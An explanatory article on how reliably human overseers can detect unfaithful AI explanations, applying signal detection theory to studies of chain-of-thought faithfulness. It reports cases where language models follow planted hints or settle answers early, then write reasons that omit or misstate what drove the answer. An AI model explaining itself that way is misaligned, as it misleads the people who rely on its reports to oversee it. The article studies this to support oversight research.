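# How reliably human overseers can detect unfaithful AI explanations

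## What reviewers are asked to detect and how detection is scored

Many AI systems give reasons for their outputs. A language model may write out its steps before it answers a question, and a program that reads medical scans may colour the regions that counted most towards its result. Overseers read these explanations partly to check that the system reached its output for acceptable reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. But an explanation can misstate what produced the output, and this check then fails unless the overseer notices.

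*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes a puzzle given to Claude 1.0, an early language model from Anthropic. A walker takes 8 steps forward and then 7 more, turns around, takes 9 steps and then 6 more, and finally turns right. The question is whether the walker ends up back at the start. The walker takes fifteen steps each way, so the answer is yes, and the model reached it by working through the moves. The researchers then added a line to the prompt in which the user guessed at an answer and asked what the model thought. This time the model's steps still led back to the start, but it answered no, on the grounds that the walker now faced a different way. Its explanation didn't mention the user's guess. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

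The remark about facing another way has some basis, because the puzzle is slightly ambiguous. Someone who saw only the second explanation could take it for a pedantic but honest reading of the question. Only comparing the two runs reveals that the explanation is unfaithful.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. A *faithful* explanation correctly reports what in the system produced the output. A *plausible* explanation is one that a reader finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Explanations can most easily be plausible without being faithful when they are post-hoc, meaning that a system or a separate method produces them after the output. Jacovi and Goldberg mention text generators that learn to explain another model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Such a generator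 learns to produce reasons that sound good, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the decision. They also describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it could lead the judge to rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

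Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only an explanation's plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. This is a strong argument against their target, the practice of asking people to rate explanations and calling the result a faithfulness score, but it goes too far as a prediction about what reviewers can detect. A reviewer often has the prompt, some knowledge of the subject and a memory of how the system handled similar cases, and any of these may carry a little information about what drove the output. Experimenters can measure whether that information is enough to matter by comparing reviewers' judgements with a truth established by other means.

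### Unfaithful explanations, faulty reasoning and wrong answers

Few studies ask reviewers to find unfaithful explanations. Most ask them to find a mistake in the stated steps or to reject a wrong answer. These are separate tasks, as a single example about a triangle shows.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The hypotenuse is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose the prompt also contains a false hint, that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model may copy the 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. Its explanation then omits the real source of the answer, the sum is false, and the result is wrong. Slight changes to the example separate these three faults.

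| What happens | Explanation | Stated reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies a false hint of 32 cm into its last step | unfaithful | faulty | wrong |
| The model takes its answer from a correct hint of 30 cm and writes out the textbook derivation | unfaithful | sound | right |
| The model really does add 25 and 144 to get 168, rounds the root to 13 and answers 30 cm | faithful | faulty | right |
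| The user mistypes the length of one leg, and the model works correctly from that figure | faithful | sound | wrong |

A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will catch the error in the third row but find nothing wrong in the second, where the explanation is unfaithful but the geometry is correct. The second row is realistic, since Turpin and colleagues found that some of their unfaithful explanations still contained sound reasoning.

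The targets overlap in practice. Barez and colleagues describe traces in which the model gives the hypotenuse as 16 in one step, uses 13 in a later step without comment, and still reaches the right perimeter. The error is evidence of unfaithfulness, since following the written steps would not lead to that answer. Perhaps for this reason, Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if its reasoning is correct *and* it reflects how the model decided. This definition may suit their question of whether people should trust what models write, but it is a poor fit for studying detection. It makes the third row of the table unfaithful too, and a reviewer could score well by checking arithmetic without learning anything about how the model reached its answers.

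Wrong answers are an even poorer proxy for unfaithful explanations. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested reasoning models partly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions whose answer key is wrong about 6.7% of the time. Those errors distort any measure of accuracy but don't affect his measure of faithfulness, because a model that switches its answer because of a hint and then makes up an unrelated reason has given an unfaithful explanation regardless of which answer the key marks as correct.

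### How experimenters establish the truth

Scoring a reviewer's flags requires knowing which explanations were unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines faithfulness for a language model's *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text the model writes before its answer. In a faithful trace, anything in the prompt (*P*) that affects the answer (*A*) does so through the trace (*C*). This definition breaks down into three requirements.

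- *Sufficiency*: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer. In the notation of information theory, the conditional entropy *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
- *Completeness*: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing. The conditional mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
- *Necessity*: changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The second explanation of the walking puzzle is sufficient, since anyone who reads it can predict the answer "no". But it is incomplete, because the user's guess affected the answer independently of the text.

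Planting a hint is the most common way to create a known failure of completeness, and Young's procedure is a clear example. He ran 12 models on 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a sentence attributing that option to a Stanford professor or a tag that looked like part of the answer key. He counted the hint as having influenced the model only if the model switched to the hinted answer. He then checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint in those cases only. Five types of text hint produced 10,276 influenced cases.

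This design reliably identifies one cause of the model's answer but doesn't identify the others. It doesn't count a hint that only strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway, and a trace that mentions the professor may still be wrong about everything else that influenced the answer. The difficulty of the reviewer's task also depends a good deal on whether the reviewer sees the prompt, a choice unrelated to the model. A reviewer who sees the hint has a task close to searching the trace for a mention of it, while one who doesn't see the prompt can judge only the quality of the reasons.

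Testing whether one sentence in a reasoning trace was necessary for a later one requires intervention. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence, kept all the others up to a chosen later sentence, had the model regenerate that later sentence, and checked whether its meaning changed. Jia and colleagues stress that no one can determine necessity from a transcript, which is usually all reviewers have.

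A third approach is to build the shortcut into the model. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was correct three times in four, so they knew beforehand which shortcut to look for. The drawback is that this setup is less realistic, and shortcuts that models learn without anyone intending it may show up differently in their explanations.

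### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose an experimenter knows which explanations in a set are unfaithful, and a reviewer reads each one and either flags it as unfaithful or passes it. Flagging an unfaithful explanation is a *hit*, and passing one is a *miss*. Flagging a faithful explanation is a *false alarm*, and passing one is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate *H* is the share of unfaithful explanations that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of faithful explanations that the reviewer flags. The miss rate and correct-rejection rate add no information, since they are 1 − *H* and 1 − *F*.

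Both rates are needed. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with a memory test in which a person sees 25 faces, all from an earlier list, and says "yes" to every one. The person gets a perfect score, but may have either an excellent memory or no memory and a habit of saying yes. Similarly, a reviewer who flags everything catches every unfaithful explanation, and an experiment that shows only unfaithful explanations cannot distinguish that reviewer from a perceptive one.

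Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and the psychology of perception in the 1950s, separates the two possibilities. It assumes that each explanation arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, and that these amounts form one bell curve for faithful explanations and another for unfaithful ones. If the reviewer has any ability to tell the two kinds apart, the curve for unfaithful explanations lies further towards the suspicious end. The curves overlap because some faithful explanations read oddly and some unfaithful ones read very well. The reviewer chooses a cutoff and flags any explanation that arouses more suspicion than that.

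*Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the peaks. With the simplest assumption, that both curves have the same width, both quantities follow from the two rates:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about +1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A *d*′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The value of *c* is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag explanations and negative when the reviewer flags them readily.

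If reviewer A flags 60% of unfaithful explanations and 30% of faithful ones, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.30) is −0.52, so *d*′ is about 0.78 and *c* about 0.14. If reviewer B flags 40% and 15%, *d*′ is also about 0.78, but *c* is about 0.64. The two are equally good at telling unfaithful explanations from faithful ones, but B needs more evidence before flagging one. The table gives their results on 100 unfaithful and 100 faithful explanations and adds a reviewer C, who flags 35% and 5%.

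| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| Misses | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| False alarms | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Correct rejections | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 62.5% | 65% |
| *d*′ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.26 |
| *c* | 0.14 | 0.64 | 1.02 |

A and B are within three points of each other on accuracy, although B misses 50% more unfaithful explanations. A and C are level on accuracy, although C is a much better judge of explanations and A catches far more of the unfaithful ones. Accuracy also shifts with the mix of cases. If only 20 of the 200 explanations were unfaithful, A would score 69% and B 80.5%, even though neither reviewer had changed. In a starker example from Wixted, one person gets 84% right and another 74%, although both have a *d*′ of exactly 2.

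If A gradually became stricter, A's hit rate and false-alarm rate would fall together and at some point match B's 40% and 15%. The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. A and B are at different points on the same curve, and C is on a higher one. A reviewer with no ability would move along the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The area under the curve measures sensitivity independently of the cutoff. It is 0.5 for the diagonal and about 0.71 for A and B, which means that if A or B were shown one faithful and one unfaithful explanation side by side, they would pick out the unfaithful one about 71% of the time. Wixted recommends such paired tests to researchers who want to avoid the cutoff altogether. Actual oversight still requires a cutoff, since explanations seldom arrive in pairs with exactly one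 unfaithful member.

The rates cannot show whether B is too cautious. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the standard formula for the best cutoff, expressed as a likelihood ratio β. The reviewer should flag an explanation when their level of suspicion is at least β times as probable if the explanation is unfaithful as it is if the explanation is faithful.

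β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(*V*<sub>CR</sub> − *V*<sub>FA</sub>) / (*V*<sub>hit</sub> − *V*<sub>miss</sub>)]

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of explanations that are unfaithful, and each *V* is the value of an outcome. B's cutoff corresponds to a β of about 1.7. With equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful explanations, that cutoff is right if a false alarm is about 1.7 times as bad as a miss. If a miss could do serious harm, B should flag far more explanations.

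Real people can also shift their criterion without a detectable change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 participants to decide whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, either as a recommendation or as material for weighing the evidence themselves. Neither accuracy nor *d*′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. All three designs that included a recommendation lowered it, by between 0.19 and 0.34, so people accepted a theme on weaker evidence. The group that got material without a recommendation stayed close to those who worked alone. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this difference. Because participants were looking for themes in word puzzles, not for unfaithful explanations or even for the AI's errors,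 the study offers a method for research on unfaithful explanations rather than evidence about how well people detect them. Each participant also judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, so the estimates for individuals are rough.

### Oversight as a detection task

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue for applying this method to the people who supervise AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Laws and guidelines call for effective oversight, which the paper defines as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system. Supervisors can't reduce risks they don't notice, so they must be able to reliably detect errors, which in the paper include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Because detecting errors means deciding under uncertainty, Langer and colleagues recommend assessing how well supervisors can tell errors from good outputs separately from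 how much evidence supervisors need before they report an error. They group the factors that affect both into features of the task, the system and the person.

Measuring reviewers' ability to recognize unfaithful explanations separately from their willingness to flag them is useful because problems with each have different remedies. If reviewers cannot tell faithful and unfaithful explanations apart, urging them to be more vigilant will mostly produce more false alarms. If they can but hesitate to flag the unfaithful ones, making it easier to raise doubts may help much more than improving the explanations.

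Gaube and colleagues describe detection as one of three ways oversight can work. In the other two, a person takes over when the system fails, or the person and system together outperform either alone. They add that detection helps only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can spot them, and there is something effective to do afterwards. Unfaithful explanations may not meet the first condition, because they may contain nothing false that a reader could point to.

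Langer and colleagues wrote about outputs, and extending their argument to explanations brings complications, some of them easy to handle. A yes-or-no flag doesn't record how suspicious a reviewer is, but an experimenter can ask for a confidence rating on a six-point scale, for example. Each point on the scale then serves as a possible cutoff, so one session yields a whole ROC curve. Hit rates of 100% and false-alarm rates of zero are also a problem, because *z* is undefined at those values. The usual correction for a perfect hit rate subtracts half a hit, so 25 hits out of 25 count as 98%. Wixted regards frequent extreme rates as a sign that the test was too easy or too short.

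Unequal variances are a bigger problem. The formulas assume that both bell curves are equally wide, but unfaithful explanations probably vary more than faithful ones, ranging from clumsy to seamless. Suppose their curve is one and a half times as wide as the faithful curve and centered one unit above it. A reviewer with a cutoff at 0.5 would then have a *d*′ of 0.83, and moving the cutoff to 1.5 would raise it to 1.17. The reviewer would seem to detect unfaithful explanations better after only becoming stricter. Readers can't check for this when a study publishes only one pair of rates. Researchers who collect confidence ratings can use the area under the ROC curve, or a version of *d*′ that allows for different widths.

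Faithfulness itself also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies what it explains and so loses something, which makes perfect faithfulness unattainable. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Even if reviewers answer on a rating scale, signal detection theory requires each explanation to be classed as faithful or unfaithful, so somebody has to decide where "faithful enough" ends. A reviewer who draws the line elsewhere will be marked as making misses or false alarms because of a difference of opinion.

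*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much that decision affects the results by running the 10,276 influenced traces from Young's other study through three automatic classifiers. A list of text patterns labelled 74.4% of the traces faithful. The same list, backed by a panel of three language models for traces that matched no pattern, labelled 82.6% faithful. A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled 69.7% faithful. It applied a stricter test, under which a trace had to give the hint as a reason for the answer, while the patterns required only that the trace mention the hint. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the two standards agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Of 2,034 such traces, 883 passed only the looser standard and 2 passed only the stricter one.

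A reviewer who applied the stricter standard to those 2,034 traces without a single mistake would, if scored by the looser standard, have a hit rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 45%. The reviewer would seem to have decent sensitivity but flag far too much. Young checked his classifiers only against one another, so there are no human labels to show which scoring is right. More technical measures do not settle the question either. Jia and colleagues compared two models on hinted questions, where one model acknowledged the hint much more often than the other. Several of their measures ranked the two in the expected order, but one, which compares a model's answers with and without access to the trace, ranked them in reverse.

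Langer and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem for unfairness, where researchers must choose a standard before they can count errors. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) chose theirs carefully in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*. They noticed that most research on how people perceive discrimination had shown participants only a few cases, often just one, and rarely any without discrimination. So they built a task with many cases of both kinds, in which people review decisions about pay raises and flag those that might be biased. A fixed rule based on performance scores determines who deserves a raise, and participants learn it before they start. Even so, not all of them applied it as taught. Participants flagged more readily when a decision denied someone a raise than when it granted one, and a further study traced this to their view of what was fair. Reviewers of explanations usually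 get no such rule, so part of what researchers record as response bias may be disagreement about what counts as unfaithful.

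## What a written reasoning trace lets a reader detect

A reader who has only the text of a trace can detect unfaithfulness only to the extent that unfaithful traces read differently from faithful ones. Skill and care cannot overcome this limit, which also helps explain why people do very well in some experiments on reasoning traces and hardly better than chance in others.

### The limit set by the text

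Let *q*(*t*) be the probability that a reviewer flags a trace with the text *t*. Let *P*<sub>unf</sub>(*t*) be the probability that an unfaithful process produces that text, and *P*<sub>faith</sub>(*t*) the probability that a faithful one does. The hit rate *H* is the sum of *q*(*t*) *P*<sub>unf</sub>(*t*) over all texts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the same sum with *P*<sub>faith</sub>(*t*). Subtracting one from the other gives

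*H* − *F* = Σ *q*(*t*) [*P*<sub>unf</sub>(*t*) − *P*<sub>faith</sub>(*t*)]

The reviewer makes this as large as possible by flagging every text for which the bracket is positive and passing all the others. The sum of the positive brackets is the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two distributions, so

*H* − *F* ≤ TV(*P*<sub>unf</sub>, *P*<sub>faith</sub>)

The distance is 0 if both processes produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

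Suppose that 10% of unfaithful traces contain a contradiction, 20% contain an odd jump and 70% read smoothly, that the shares for faithful traces are 2%, 13% and 85%, and that nothing else in the text differs. The distance is then 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.15. A reviewer who flags every contradiction and every jump gets 30% hits and 15% false alarms, and nobody can widen that 15-point gap by reading the smooth traces more closely. No reviewer could match Reviewer A from the earlier example on these traces, because 60% hits and 30% false alarms would require a 30-point gap.

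The limit applies to *H* − *F*, not directly to *d*′. A reviewer who flagged only the contradictions would have a smaller *H* − *F* (10% − 2%) but a higher *d*′ (0.77 instead of 0.51), because these invented categories don't follow the bell curves that *d*′ assumes. The limit also depends on everything the reviewer sees, so adding the prompt or a second run of the same question can raise it but not lower it.

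Nobody can calculate the distance for real traces because there are far too many possible texts, but any detector that works from the text gives a lower bound on it. If the area under a detector's ROC curve is *a*, the distance is at least 1 − √(2(1 − *a*)), so an area of 0.75 implies a distance of at least 0.29.

### Contradictions and omissions

Contradictions, such as a hypotenuse that changes length between steps, make an unfaithful trace easier to detect because a patient reader can find them in the text. An omission may leave no such evidence. For example, a model that took its answer from a hint may leave out the hint and give a textbook derivation that an honest solver could also have written.

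*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports a case in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, wrongly chose option E on an algebra question. When the researchers asked again and suggested the correct option, B, the model wrote a tidy derivation of B that never mentioned the suggestion. They collected 185 such switches from Llama and 70 from Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. For comparison, they kept 428 Llama traces and 464 Qwen traces from problems the models had solved without help.

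The researchers' measurements suggest that hinted traces can be partly distinguished from genuine reasoning over many traces, although the researchers call them externally indistinguishable. Simple surface features of the text separated the two groups with an ROC area of 0.63 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, reached 0.75 and 0.84. The researchers got those activations by feeding the question and the finished trace back through the model without the hint. The probe therefore had no information beyond the words a reader would see, but it could use the model's processing of them. By the formula above, the distance between the two kinds of text is at least about 0.30 for Llama and 0.43 for Qwen. The text therefore limits a human reader less than the researchers' description implies, but much of the remaining evidence may be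 in a form that people cannot use.

Those figures probably overstate how much the traces themselves reveal. The comparison traces came from problems the model could solve and the switched ones from problems it had failed, and a probe given only the question scored 0.65 and 0.66. The labels are also uncertain. The models solved 59% of the failed problems when they retried them without a hint, so in some of the apparent switches, the model may have solved the problem itself on the second attempt.

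A trace can also conceal when the model settled on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models for this on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer using the *logit lens*, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its output. They treated the model as committed once that probability passed 30%, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the text by then. The model's commitment and its text matched on only 61.9% of steps.

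Of the roughly 168,000 mismatches, 58% occurred at steps where the estimated probability hardly changed. Li and colleagues call these confabulated steps and interpret them as reasoning written for show after the model's answer is already settled. Two interventions support this interpretation. Replacing the text of such steps with text from elsewhere left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting a trace off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

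The 58% is still hard to interpret. A step counts as confabulated if the two measures disagree and the probability barely changes, which includes steps where the answer already appears in the text but the estimated probability stays low. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces that did not meet the paper's test for early commitment, which requires the model to settle on an answer at least two steps before the text does. The interventions are good evidence that many steps contribute nothing to the answer, but they don't establish that 58% of mismatches are afterthoughts.

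Li and colleagues also asked three language models to label each of 300 traces with one of five kinds of mismatch. The majority choice matched the label based on activations only 24% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the behaviour is invisible in the text, but that doesn't follow. The judges gave one label to each whole trace, while the activation-based method labelled single steps. In 82% of their labels the judges chose "premature convergence", meaning that the model had settled early, which is close to what Li and colleagues believe was happening. It is also unclear what the judges saw, since the main text mentions only the trace but an appendix adds summary signals from the activation analysis. No judge had to tell faithful traces from unfaithful ones, so the 24% doesn't measure how often judges can detect an unfaithful trace.

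### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

To judge whether a trace reports how the model got its answer, a reader needs some idea of which sentences influenced which. Levy and colleagues tested whether people could identify these influences, using 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 grade-school math problems. They found the real dependencies by deleting one sentence at a time and having the model rewrite a later one. The models always chose their most probable next word, so chance could not account for a change. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and set aside the rest. They checked 200 of these ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

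Each of the 50 questions showed a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted. Participants also saw how the changed target would begin. The researchers picked the three wrong options at random from sentences that didn't influence the target, rather than choosing them to mislead. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited online. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question and could earn a bonus for a high score.

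Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant got 48% and the worst 12%. None of technical background, more education or frequent use of AI predicted a better score, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

To compare this with other detection results, it helps to convert it to *d*′. The standard model for a four-way choice assumes that each option makes an impression of some strength, that the correct option's impression is stronger by *d*′ on average, and that the person picks the strongest. The chance of a correct choice is then

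*P*(correct) = ∫ *f*(*x* − *d*′) Φ(*x*)³ d*x*

where *f* is the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*. A score of 29% corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.15. In a yes-or-no task, an unbiased reviewer with that sensitivity would flag 53% of the targets and 47% of everything else.

Pooling people's judgements gave somewhat better accuracy than the average participant achieved, but the pooled answers were still wrong more often than right. At least half of the participants agreed on an answer for 25 of the 50 questions, and that answer was correct for 40% of the 25. The paper's abstract gives 42%, but this must be a slip, since 10 correct answers out of 25 make 40% and 11 make 44%. Taking the most popular answer to all 50 questions also gives 40%.

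The 29% average combines very different results for the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces, a *d*′ of about 0.45, and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Because the study used so few questions from each model, the average depends a good deal on which ones the researchers selected, and having many participants doesn't fix that.

One question shows why the task was hard for people. In the problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have started by planning its calculation instead of repeating the figure. Another option restates the problem, including the 60 meters, and looks like the obvious source.

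Participants who picked the restatement were wrong about the effect of deleting it, but their mistake was understandable. Deleting it made no difference because the model could still get the distance from the prompt. Deletion measures what a sentence adds when everything else is still there, so it can miss information that the model uses but has from two places. It also picks up changes in the order of the exposition that don't affect the answer. Both models always solved these easy problems, and a different opening remark would hardly have changed the result.

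The 0.15 figure does not measure how well people detect unfaithful explanations, because nobody in the experiment saw a set of faithful and unfaithful traces or flagged any of them. Levy and colleagues describe their task as a necessary condition for understanding what a trace shows about the model. This seems right for anyone who wants to reconstruct the computation from the text, but a reviewer looking for one suspicious sign, such as an unexplained change of answer, may not need to reconstruct anything.

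Despite these poor scores, trained readers can agree closely on how the steps in a trace fit together. In *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), four researchers marked how the steps in 31 traces built on one another, with two working independently on each trace. Their agreement on the links was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper then took links that a language model had marked on a larger set of traces and compared them with a measure of influence inside the reasoning model. The measure is how much the model's predictions for a later step change when an earlier step is hidden. It predicted the links about as well as picking the nearest earlier steps. The model's internal dependencies may therefore follow a different pattern from the links, or the measure may be too noisy to show a match.

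Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured importance in a way that avoids some of the problems with deletion. They stopped a trace after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step is important if adding it changes that probability. In one trace, the model wrote two remarks that read almost the same, each questioning its earlier work. The probability of its final answer did not move after the first, about a possible error in the problem setup, but rose from about 52% to 94% after the second, about whether point A was in the wrong place.

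Du and colleagues then tested, without human participants, whether language models could find the important steps from the text alone. The traces came from small Qwen3 models working on math problems, and only about 2% of the steps changed the probability by more than 10 points. The researchers scored each judge by its average precision, which is the share of its chosen steps that were important, averaged over all cutoffs. Guessing would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6 because the measurements contain random error.

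Judges without special training beat guessing, but the best of them reached only about a ninth of a perfect judge's score. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a right one. When these models picked the 0.5% of steps they considered most important, their picks were accurate 55 to 60% of the time for wrong answers and 8 to 16% for right ones. Part of this gap may arise because the most important step in a wrong trace is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. Reviewers need the trace more when an answer looks right than when they already know it is wrong, but even the trained models could recover little from traces with right answers.

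When a judge performs poorly, the text may still contain information that a better judge could find. But larger trained models did hardly better than small ones, which is some evidence that the judges weren't simply too crude.

Du and colleagues used the same method to test how a hint affects a trace. They gave a Qwen3 model 100 stories in which, by strong consensus, the narrator had behaved badly, and added a cue that the narrator was not in the wrong. The model agreed with the cue 95% of the time, compared with 37% when it didn't see the cue. The share of traces with at least one step that noticeably changed the model's likely answer fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In the rest of the cued traces, even steps that mentioned the cue had no such effect. This resembles the performative reasoning that Li and colleagues describe, but was measured without looking inside the model.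 However, a step can be necessary without changing the likely answer. A strong model evaluating a logical expression may need to work out each part and yet be certain to do so correctly, in which case none of the steps changes the odds.

### Errors planted in the text

People do far better when they are looking for a mistake in the written text. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logical problems in six formats and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Fifty participants, recruited in university classes, either picked the step with the error, said there was none, or said they couldn't tell.

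The last column of the table gives the *d*′ calculated from each pair of rates, counting a hit only when someone located the error. This is conservative because someone who noticed a problem but blamed the wrong step is counted as having missed it.

| Format | Errors located | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step trace | 95.5% | 7.7% | 3.1 |
| Series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 2.1 |
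| One trace chosen by majority vote among several | 73.2% | 12.5% | 1.8 |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 1.4 |
| Plan, then execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 1.0 |
| General template, then application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 1.0 |

Even the lowest *d*′ here is more than six times the 0.15 from Levy and colleagues' test. The ranking of the formats is less certain. Each participant judged each format only once for errors, which leaves at most 50 judgements per format, divided between altered and unaltered solutions. The factual problems also had errors in only two of the formats, so the formats were not tested in quite the same way.

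These figures are not evidence that people can detect unfaithful explanations. Planting a contradiction in only one group of texts makes the difference between the groups large by design. As in the triangle example, participants could find the error by checking the sums or rereading the problem, without knowing how GPT-5 had reached its answer.

Another problem is that Lim and colleagues knew the unaltered solutions contained no planted error but did not test whether they were faithful. If GPT-5 had recognized a familiar problem and invented a derivation to fit the answer, a participant who sensed this and flagged a step would have been scored as raising a false alarm. That scoring was appropriate for proofreading, which is what the experiment measured.

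Errors that models make on their own are also a poor guide to what produced the answer. Lee and colleagues used language models to mark errors in long math and science traces and follow their consequences. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the faulty steps had no chain of links to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6% were linked to a correct answer, and 14.4% to a wrong one. These percentages are based on links in the text, which the same paper found to be a weak guide to influence inside the model.

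### Labels made by reading

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *FaithCoT-Bench* to provide what these experiments lack, a large set of traces labelled faithful or unfaithful. Four models answered questions in logic, algebra, biology and general knowledge, with the general-knowledge questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Two experts on language-model reasoning labelled the traces independently, discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and then checked each other's labels again. They discarded any case they could not settle. Their agreement on the final labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects.

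This agreement is high, but it was measured after the labels had been discussed and the hardest cases removed. More importantly, it shows only that the two readers came to agree. They could not look inside the models, and they did not delete steps or plant hints. Their instructions were to disregard whether the answer was correct and to look for breaks in the reasoning or signs of invented justification, such as one-sided discussion of the options. Skipped steps were the most common sign.

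One published example shows how uncertain a verdict of unfaithfulness can be. A model had to say what the word "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it never stood for anything. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but it's hard to see what it overturned. Even if the argument had a gap, the model's actual reasoning might have had the same gap, and the trace would then be a faithful record of poor reasoning.

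Unfaithful labels appear to be strongly associated with wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues analyzed the released data and found that 233 of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful, or 69%, had wrong answers. The association is weaker in Shen and colleagues' paper, at 204 of 389, or 52%. Some of the labels seem to differ between the two sources, so sample size alone doesn't explain the gap. Both have almost the same number of right answers (790 in the paper and 789 in the released data), but 185 of these are labelled unfaithful in the paper and 107 in the release. The 69% therefore describes one version of one dataset and isn't a general estimate of how often unfaithful explanations accompany wrong answers.

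Because of this connection, a detector can score well against these labels just by noticing wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues tested this on 633 traces from the two open models in the dataset. The table gives areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | All traces | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every wrong answer unfaithful | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
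| Language model as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Effect of removing steps | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The method in the top row requires the answer key, so it isn't a usable detector, but it beat every automatic measure except the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The judge was given the question and the trace but not the key. Across all 1,303 labelled traces, its area under the ROC curve was 0.83 for right answers and 0.68 for wrong ones, equivalent to a *d*′ of about 1.35 and 0.66 if both bell curves are equally wide. The judge was much worse at detecting unfaithful traces when the answer was wrong, because it then had to distinguish them from honest mistakes.

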